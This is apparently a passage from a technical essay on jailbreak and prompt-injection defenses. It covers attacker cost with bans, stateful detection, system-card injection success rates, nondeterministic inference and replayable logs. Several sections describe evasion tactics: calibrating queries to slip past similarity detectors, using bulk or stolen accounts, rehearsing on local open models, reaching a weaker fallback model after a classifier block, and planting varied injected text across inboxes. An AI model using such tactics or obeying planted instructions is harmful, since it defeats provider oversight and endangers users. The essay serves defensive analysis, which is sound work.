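SAGE and Llama Guard 3 fail against different attacks, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using both, though they did not test the combination. With the unchanged disguise, the attacker succeeded on 13 requests against Llama Guard 3 and 67 against SAGE. With random letter changes, the attacker succeeded on 16 against Llama Guard 3 and 3 against SAGE. Applying the disguise to a new paraphrase each time defeats each check on its own, on 57 and 74 requests.

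Two safety checks add less protection if they tend to miss the same attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 1,119 actions by AI agents, using four language models as judges and one set of fixed rules. Two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks. If each missed 10% of dangerous actions, the pair would miss about 4% to 6%, compared with 1% for two independent checks. The fixed rules and one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1 checks, close to full independence. SAGE and Llama Guard 3 both rely on language models, so their mistakes may overlap more than those of a judge and a fixed rule. Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapts to the checks.

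## What a failed attempt costs the attacker

Safety checks, votes and secret markers all lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This deters attackers only if failing has consequences for them, because otherwise they will make more attempts.

### The price of one success

Let *c* be the price of an attempt, *d* the probability that a failed attempt leads to a ban, and *B* the cost of a ban, including the time and money needed to replace the account. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, of which (1 − *p*)/*p* fail. The expected cost of one success is then

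c/p + dB(1 − p)/p

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 250-token request with a 200-token answer costs one cent. Suppose that *p* is 1%, that 5% of failures lead to a ban, and that a ban costs the attacker $20. The attacker then needs 100 attempts on average to succeed, which cost $1. The 99 failures lead to an average of 4.95 bans, which cost $99.

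| Success per attempt | Cost of attempts | Cost of bans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.10 | $9 | $9.10 |
| 1% | $1 | $99 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $999 | $1,009 |
| 0.01% | $100 | $9,999 | $10,099 |

If a harmful answer is worth $50 to the attacker, the search stops being worthwhile once the success rate falls to about 2%. Without bans, the operator would have to push the rate down to about 0.02% for the same effect.

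Bans also make noise more useful as a defense. In the earlier example, an attacker improving an input step by step needed 400 queries to compare two inputs because of noise. Those queries cost $4 at a cent each, and if they all count as failures, the expected bans add another $400.

### Rate limits, bans and reviews

A rate limit makes failed attempts take longer but doesn't make them more expensive. Ordinary limits are too high to matter much. At 50 requests a minute, 100 attempts take two minutes and 10,000 take less than three and a half hours. A limit on blocked requests is more effective. If an account can have only ten blocked requests a day, 99 failures take about ten days.

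A strict rule also affects honest users, as it did with the crash watchers that accompanied address randomization. Cunningham and colleagues tried classifiers that flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, a customer who sends 2,000 harmless requests a year would trigger about one refusal. If 5% of refusals led to a ban, about one such customer in 20 would lose their account every year. Providers therefore need more evidence than a single refusal, such as a series of similar blocked requests or a conversation that keeps returning to the same prohibited subject.

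Collecting this evidence takes time, and a late ban costs the attacker much less than an early one. If the provider reviews accounts once a week, for example, the attacker can complete the whole search from one account, keep the answer, and lose only that account. A success then costs about $21 instead of $100.

A provider can still learn from a later review whether a jailbreak works and who has used it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined outputs a researcher had presented as evidence of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that some came from other models and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It then reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

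Providers can also reduce the value of a success. An attacker who finds an input that works for 50 different requests needs only one search for all of them. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes a system at Cisco designed to end this reuse quickly. Every night, software collects reports of new attacks and ranks them by how practical they are and how likely people are to use them. Analysts then write signatures, which are rules that match a known attack's text, and test them against a large collection of prompts to avoid blocking legitimate uses. The signatures provide protection while the company retrains its detection models, which takes longer. They work best against fixed templates, so an attacker who rewrites the text may get past them.

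### Recognizing a search from its queries

Stateful detection records queries and looks for patterns that reveal a search, since each query may look harmless on its own. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed this for image classifiers. The system compares each new image with earlier ones from the same account. If the average distance to the nearest of them is too small, it bans the account as an attacker's. This works because a step-by-step attack has to test many slightly different versions of one picture.

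An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over many accounts. Blacklight, a defense from 2022, counters this by comparing images across all accounts and rejecting those too similar to earlier ones. The Blacklight paper reports that the defense detected all eight attacks tested, often after only a handful of queries.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to evade these defenses. The method first sends test queries to learn how similar two images can be before the defense rejects one. It then adjusts an existing attack so that its queries differ just enough to avoid rejection. This raised success rates against recent stateful defenses from almost 0% to almost 100% on several image datasets.

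Stateful detection should work best on language models against an attacker who keeps resending the same text, since the operator only has to look for exact matches. Sampling gives this attacker more chances, but each one adds another identical entry to the log. A deterministic service forces the attacker to vary the text, which makes the attempts harder to connect. Random letter changes are still fairly easy to recognize, because the request has to stay readable. Paraphrases are harder to recognize, and a program can write them.

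But similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. People regenerate answers they dislike, and companies send thousands of requests built from one template. An operator could reduce false alarms by counting only requests that resemble ones it has already blocked. An attacker who varies the text more to avoid detection may also make it less effective, so even imperfect detection can lower the success rate of the remaining attempts.

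### Many accounts, stolen keys and local models

The formula gives very different results for attackers with different resources. The prices in the next table are invented, and *p* is 1% throughout.

| Source of attempts | Price per attempt | Chance of a ban per failure | Cost of a ban | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account that is hard to replace | $0.01 | 5% | $20 | $100 |
| Accounts bought in bulk | $0.01 | 5% | $1 | $5.95 |
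| Stolen keys | $0 | 5% | $2 | $9.90 |
| Open model on the attacker's computer | $0.0001 | 0% | none | $0.01 |

Some groups can get accounts cheaply. At five bans per success, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the copying campaign that Anthropic disclosed would allow about 4,800 successes. Requiring identity checks or a deposit would raise *B* but also burden honest customers.

An attacker who steals the key to a company's account pays nothing for attempts, because the company gets the bill. Any ban also falls on the company. If the company normally sends a lot of traffic, the attacker's failures may be harder to notice, and the provider may hesitate to cut off a paying customer.

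AI agents could reduce the work of replacing accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test in which an agent runs an influence campaign on simulated social media and has to adapt to account bans and activity limits. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario, compared with 24 for the equivalent version of Mythos 5. The score covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how well the agent dealt with bans. An agent that can keep such a campaign going could probably also manage accounts for a jailbreak search.

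On a local copy of an open model, no provider can observe or punish failures. If the open model can give the harmful answer, the attacker doesn't need a hosted service. Otherwise, the attacker can practice on the open model before attacking the hosted one. *JailBound*'s transferred attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 21% of the time. At that rate, and with the original prices for attempts and bans, a success would cost $3.81 instead of $100. The attacker still fails many times, but mostly on the local copy, where failures are free.

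### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Developers publish the results of safety tests on new models in system cards. The next table shows prompt injection results from cards that give success rates for more than one number of attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from The Decoder and VentureBeat.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
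| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% (200) |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark (2026) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% (15) |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15) |

The tests used different attacks, so only the last three rows are directly comparable. The 2026 benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that people wrote during public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others reached between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

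Attack success on the newer Claude models was still rising at 15 attempts, so we can infer little from the figures about an attacker who makes hundreds. The attacks were also fixed in advance. For a harder test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes that check an agent's tool results for injected instructions. The table shows the results for the stronger of two versions of this attacker, with the models' extended reasoning turned on.

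| Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% → 12.8% | 38 → 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% → 34.1% | 40 → 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% → 18.2% | 40 → 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% → 15.8% | 36 → 35 |

On Opus 5, the probes stopped most attempts but did not protect any scenario against 200 attempts. They increased the number of failures per success from 0.1 to 4.5. If each failure has an expected ban cost of $1, the ban cost per success rises from $0.10 to $4.49. If failures are free, the probes only delay the attacker slightly. They were more effective against the weaker version of the attacker, reducing the number of Opus 5 scenarios with a success from 27 to 11.

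Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first obstacle disappears if an attacker can install the same agent and practice on it. How much detection matters depends on how quickly the provider responds and how much a ban harms the attacker.

A block did not always end the attempt, either. When the cybersecurity classifier stopped a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, which gave the attacker another chance against a weaker model. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 without probes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. On the benchmark of fixed attacks, however, the fallback made no noticeable difference.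 The success rate was 0.06% through Opus 4.8 and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 answered.

### One try in somebody else's session

An attacker who plants instructions in an email or web page may get only one try in each victim's session. A less reliable attack is less likely to succeed against each victim, but the attacker can make up for this by planting the same text in many places. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works 0.1% of the time and outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one agent. Sending another email costs almost nothing, and the attacker doesn't necessarily lose an account when an injection fails.

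Even a test with no successes doesn't rule out such an attack. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 through a web browser succeeded, compared with 29 without the safeguards. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.27% would be consistent with this result. At that rate, a page that reached 10,000 agents would hijack about 27 of them.

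Failures become costly to this attacker if one detection protects everyone else. Suppose an injection works 1% of the time, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting the provider, which then blocks the text everywhere. If agents read the text one after another, the attacker can expect only

0.01 / (0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.2

victims before the block. If 1,000 agents read it before the provider can react, the attacker can expect ten. The attacker can also send a different wording to each inbox, so that blocking one text doesn't stop the others.

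## What randomness costs in reproducibility

A randomized defense makes a service harder to predict for its own staff as well as for attackers. Engineers who test a model or investigate an incident often need to replay a recorded request and get exactly the same output. Replays can also fail without a randomized defense, because many services give varying answers even at temperature zero.

### Different answers at temperature zero

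Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A model's scores come from a very large number of additions, whose order depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. If a request is alone, two parts of the processor share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, one part computes the whole sum as ((a + b) + c) + d.

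Most of the resulting differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

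In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,319 math problems at three levels of server load. The wording changed for 790 problems but the final answer changed for only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For an agent, a single changed word can mean a different action. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that 2 of 188 function calls changed when the batch changed. Larsen found that rounding can also change whether a model refuses a request.

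Thinking Machines Lab found that the usual software repeats its results exactly if the whole batch is the same, so it rejects the common explanation that results vary because parallel computations finish in an unpredictable order. Qi and colleagues found an exception on one type of Nvidia processor, where the default software for a model's attention step gave varying answers even when a request ran alone. In one case, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to put another token ahead. The variation disappeared when they switched that software off.

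### The price of deterministic serving

The most direct remedy is batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program for one operation on a graphics processor, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. It is slower because it can't adapt to the amount of work. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, both offer a deterministic mode that uses these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of the same test, while its deterministic mode always produced one.

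Researchers have since looked for methods with less overhead. *EigenAI* (2026) uses faster deterministic kernels. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lets the server generate tokens as usual, then recomputes them in short blocks with a fixed order of additions and discards everything after the first mismatch. *CoRun* processes each prompt alone and fills every later batch to the same size. *Detent* keeps the fast kernels but fixes the settings that the software would otherwise adjust to the batch. *BlockLock* fixes the shape of the computation only for requests that need protection.

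| Method | Measured by | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels (2025) | Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 answers |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 24–36% lower throughput |
| vLLM's deterministic mode | Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
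| *Detent* | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |
| *EigenAI* | *EigenAI* | About 1.8% more time per answer |
| *BlockLock* | Qi and colleagues | 0.5–0.8% more time per answer |

These tests used different models, hardware and workloads, so the rows give only a rough ranking. *BlockLock*'s low figure is relative to plain PyTorch, a general machine learning library, and leaves out the time requests spend queueing. The highest figures for the SGLang and vLLM modes come from overloaded servers, where slower processing made the queue grow. In the two tests reported at loads the modes could handle, they still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as *Detent*.

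A service can repeat an answer exactly without greedy decoding if it records the sampling seed and ties the random numbers to the request. Xin and colleagues tested this on three models at temperature 1. All 512 answers from each model were identical when the request ran again in a different batch, but throughput was 8% to 16% lower than in ordinary serving. SGLang's deterministic mode failed a similar test whenever another request in the batch used different sampling settings.

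### Objections to deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference is the wrong goal, and criticize Thinking Machines Lab's position directly. They distinguish three kinds of stability:

- Bitwise determinism: the output is identical every time.
- Distributional reproducibility: each possible output appears about equally often from one set of runs to the next.
- Semantic stability: the words may differ, but the meaning and the safety of the answer don't.

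They would give priority to the last two, because a single fixed answer leaves out other answers that the model is also likely to give. On math and reasoning questions, models' greedy answers were often wrong when at least one of several samples was correct. For one DeepSeek model, sampling raised accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points. But the comparison favors sampling, because a question counted as solved if any sample was right, and a user would still have to work out which one.

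Most of this evidence is about greedy decoding, which is separate from fixing the order of additions. Sampling with recorded seeds preserves the full range of answers and still lets staff repeat any of them. Joshi and colleagues also accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether it should be the default. Their warning about safety tests applies either way, because replaying one draw doesn't show how often other draws would be harmful.

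### Attack success rates that change on a rerun

Safety testers face the same uncertainty in their own measurements. Monteuuis and colleagues treat the attack success rate as a random quantity because both the search for a jailbreak and the judge's verdict can change between runs.

The paper gives an example with ten answers, of which seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline. If the judge flags each borderline answer half the time, the measured success rate can range from 70% to 100% for the same attack and the same answers. In the paper's experiments, an attack was counted as successful only if the judge gave several harmful verdicts in a row. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The stricter requirement made no difference with the judge at temperature 0, so the whole drop came from the judge's randomness.

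The search adds its own variation, since an input that worked once may have succeeded by chance. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only inputs that had succeeded ten times in a row, the success rate in the later evaluation rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Repeating the search with other seeds usually changed the result by at most 20 points, but by 50 in one Best-of-N test. The small test set contributed to this variation, because each of its ten requests counted for ten points. The attacks' ranking by strength stayed the same, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

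Requiring ten flags in a row is strict, since an answer that the judge flags 90% of the time would meet that requirement only 35% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that humans confirm. A measured rate of 40% and a precision of 50% would give a corrected rate of 20%. Precision varies between attacks and between models, so each combination needs its own human labels.

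### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*, when that bound is small. Testers therefore need about 3,000 attempts with no successes to show that the rate is at most 0.1%. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 4,700 in total.

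A randomized service can multiply this work. If it has eight configurations and the testers want to show that each has a success rate of at most 0.1%, they need 8 × 3,000 = 24,000 clean trials. That gives 95% confidence in each bound separately. To be 95% confident in all eight bounds at once, they would need about 41,000. The number also grows quickly as the operator adds options. Ten system prompts, three models and two classifiers make 60 combinations, which would need 180,000 trials even for 95% confidence in each bound separately.

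Testers could instead make 3,000 attempts on the service as it normally runs, with a random configuration each time. If none succeeded, the test would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the average success rate, but each configuration would have only about 375 trials, enough for a bound of 0.8%. The average is sufficient if the service draws a new configuration for every request and attackers can't influence the draw. But if a draw lasts for a session or an account, an attacker may reach a weak configuration and stay there. At a success rate of 0.8%, 100 attempts have a 55% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% at a rate of 0.1%.

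The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Sending 100 requests 30 times each does not give the same information as sending 3,000 different requests. If 1% of all harmful requests succeeded every time and the rest never did, a test with 100 requests would miss the problem 37% of the time, however often it repeated them. And the bound covers only attacks like those in the test, so a new kind of attack could exceed it.

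The bound must be much stricter for persistent attackers. To show that someone who makes 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 58,000 trials without a successful attack, even if every request were equally difficult.

### What a published success rate should state

Papers should report how many attempts the attacker had for each request, the model's temperature, the number of seeds, and how much results varied across them. They should also identify the judge and give its temperature and its rule for counting a success. For a randomized defense, readers need to know which configurations were tested and whether each randomly drawn configuration lasted for one request or longer.

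Monteuuis and colleagues propose a shorter checklist: the number of consecutive successes the search required, the number of harmful verdicts the evaluation required, and the judge's temperature. They consider the model's temperature and the seed less important because these rarely changed the ranking of attacks in their tests. That is reasonable for comparing attacks on a single fixed model, but a tester who repeats requests also needs the model's temperature, because at temperature zero 100 attempts with the same text may be equivalent to a single attempt.

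### Incidents, bug reports, regression tests and audits

When an agent does something harmful, the log may record what it did but not why. Investigators can look for the cause by rerunning the request with one thing changed, such as a suspicious web page removed. If they can't reproduce the original result first, they don't know whether a different outcome comes from the change or from a new random draw. If an attack works on 2% of draws, they would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

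Bug reports from outside have the same problem. A researcher may report a working jailbreak that the provider's staff can't reproduce because they drew a stronger system prompt or another model variant. The provider can solve this by attaching an identifier to every answer, which the researcher includes in the report. Staff can use the identifier to look up the draw, but it doesn't reveal the draw to the researcher.

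Regression tests check whether a change to the software has broken something that used to work. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists them among the tools built on the false assumption that greedy decoding is reproducible. If the change was not supposed to affect the model's output, replaying one run exactly after the change can confirm that it didn't. If the change is a new version of the model, fixing the seed helps less, because the same random number can select a different token once the probabilities have changed. Testers then have to compare success rates, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes more than a thousand answers from each version.

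An outside auditor has to check the operator's claims without relying on its word. Deterministic serving makes this easier because anyone with the same hardware, software and settings can rerun a logged request and compare every bit of the output. If the operator secretly draws a configuration for each request, it could show the auditor only its strongest one. To rule this out, the operator can compute each draw from a secret key and the request's number, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the key in advance. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the key, but once the auditor receives the key, they can check it against the fingerprint and recompute every draw.

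### Prompt caching

Random system prompts can also raise the cost of serving. Before a model writes an answer, it processes the whole input and stores intermediate results for each token. Prompt caching keeps these results so the next request with the same beginning can reuse them, and providers may pass on some of the saving as a discount. Each token's results depend on all the tokens before it, so a request can reuse them only up to the first token that differs. In the chats that Xin and colleagues replayed, about 64% of the input tokens repeated the previous turn.

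Suppose an operator sends 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions with each 500-token user message. The table uses Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens and assumes cached tokens cost a tenth of that. The random marker is 40 tokens long, and the calculation ignores any charge for creating the cache.

| Position of the random marker | Input cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| No marker | $12.00 |
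| Before the fixed instructions | $84.32 |
| After the fixed instructions | $12.32 |

Putting the marker first makes the input seven times as expensive, while putting it after the instructions adds less than 3% to the cost. The fixed instructions can explain that a marker will follow and how the model should treat the text inside it. Operators would need to test whether models follow a marker as well when it comes after the instructions.

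In a long conversation, the marker should also come after the earlier turns, because replacing an old marker near the beginning would force the service to process the entire conversation again. The operator can leave earlier turns unchanged and add a new marker only around the latest untrusted text. Old markers remain visible to the model, so the instructions must make clear that only the newest one counts.

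Varying the wording of the whole system prompt is practical if the operator chooses from a small pool. Ten wordings need ten cached copies, which all stay in use on a busy service but may expire on a quiet one. Each model variant also needs its own cache, so switching variants mid-conversation means reprocessing the whole conversation. Keeping one wording and one variant for a whole session avoids this, but the random choice then stays fixed for that session. Random sampling of the answer and random thresholds in a safety check don't affect the cache, because they leave the model's input unchanged.

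Caching can also complicate replay, because whether part of the input was already cached can change the order of additions and therefore the output. *Detent* gives the same output either way. The *LLM-42* prototype does not support sharing caches between requests or turns, so it would lose much of the benefit of caching in long conversations.

### Secret draws that staff can replay

An operator can avoid much of the conflict between randomness and reproducibility by hiding each random draw from users but recording it for staff and auditors. The record should include the model version, system prompt, marker, temperature, sampling seed, and the version and threshold of every safety check. It also needs the settings of the serving software, because the wording of some answers changed when Xin and colleagues tuned *Detent* differently for two levels of load.

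The random numbers must not depend on other users. *CoRun* gives each request its own random number generator, which stays with the request when it moves to another place in the batch. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode computes the random numbers from the seed with a hash function, so the same input and seed always produce the same token.

Recording the draws takes little space. At 100 bytes per request, a billion requests fill 100 gigabytes. But a replay also needs the full text of the conversation and everything an agent read from websites and databases. That data takes far more storage and often contains personal information, so operators will want to limit how long they keep it and who can see it. Once it is deleted, the recorded draws alone can't recreate the answer.

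The log is also a target for attackers, because a stolen key would reveal every future draw computed from it. The operator should replace the key regularly and store old keys where the serving machines can't reach them. Users should not be able to choose the seed, because they could then compare two inputs more easily by holding it constant.

Exact replay also requires deterministic serving, which causes the slowdowns listed in the table. *LLM-42* and *BlockLock* can reduce the slowdown by making only selected requests deterministic. This works for planned tests and audits but not for incidents, because nobody knows in advance which request will cause one. An operator who wants to be able to replay any incident exactly has to serve all traffic deterministically.

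A less demanding alternative is to feed the recorded answer back into the model and calculate how likely each token was. Because the tokens are already fixed, small rounding differences change the probabilities slightly but not the answer. This can show whether the answer was typical or rare and help an auditor check that the stated model could have produced it, but it does not prove that every bit matches.

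Even with a complete log, an operator can't reproduce an answer on different equipment. Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to the same hardware, software versions, number formats and division of the model among processors. *BlockLock* also requires the same batch size. An operator that replaces its processors or silently updates a model must keep the old system running or accept that it can replay older incidents only approximately.

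A log doesn't help outside researchers if they can't see it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models because providers change them without notice and because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Secret random draws would add another source of variation that outside researchers could neither control nor record. They could still estimate average success rates from many attempts, but bans and rate limits are meant to prevent those attempts.
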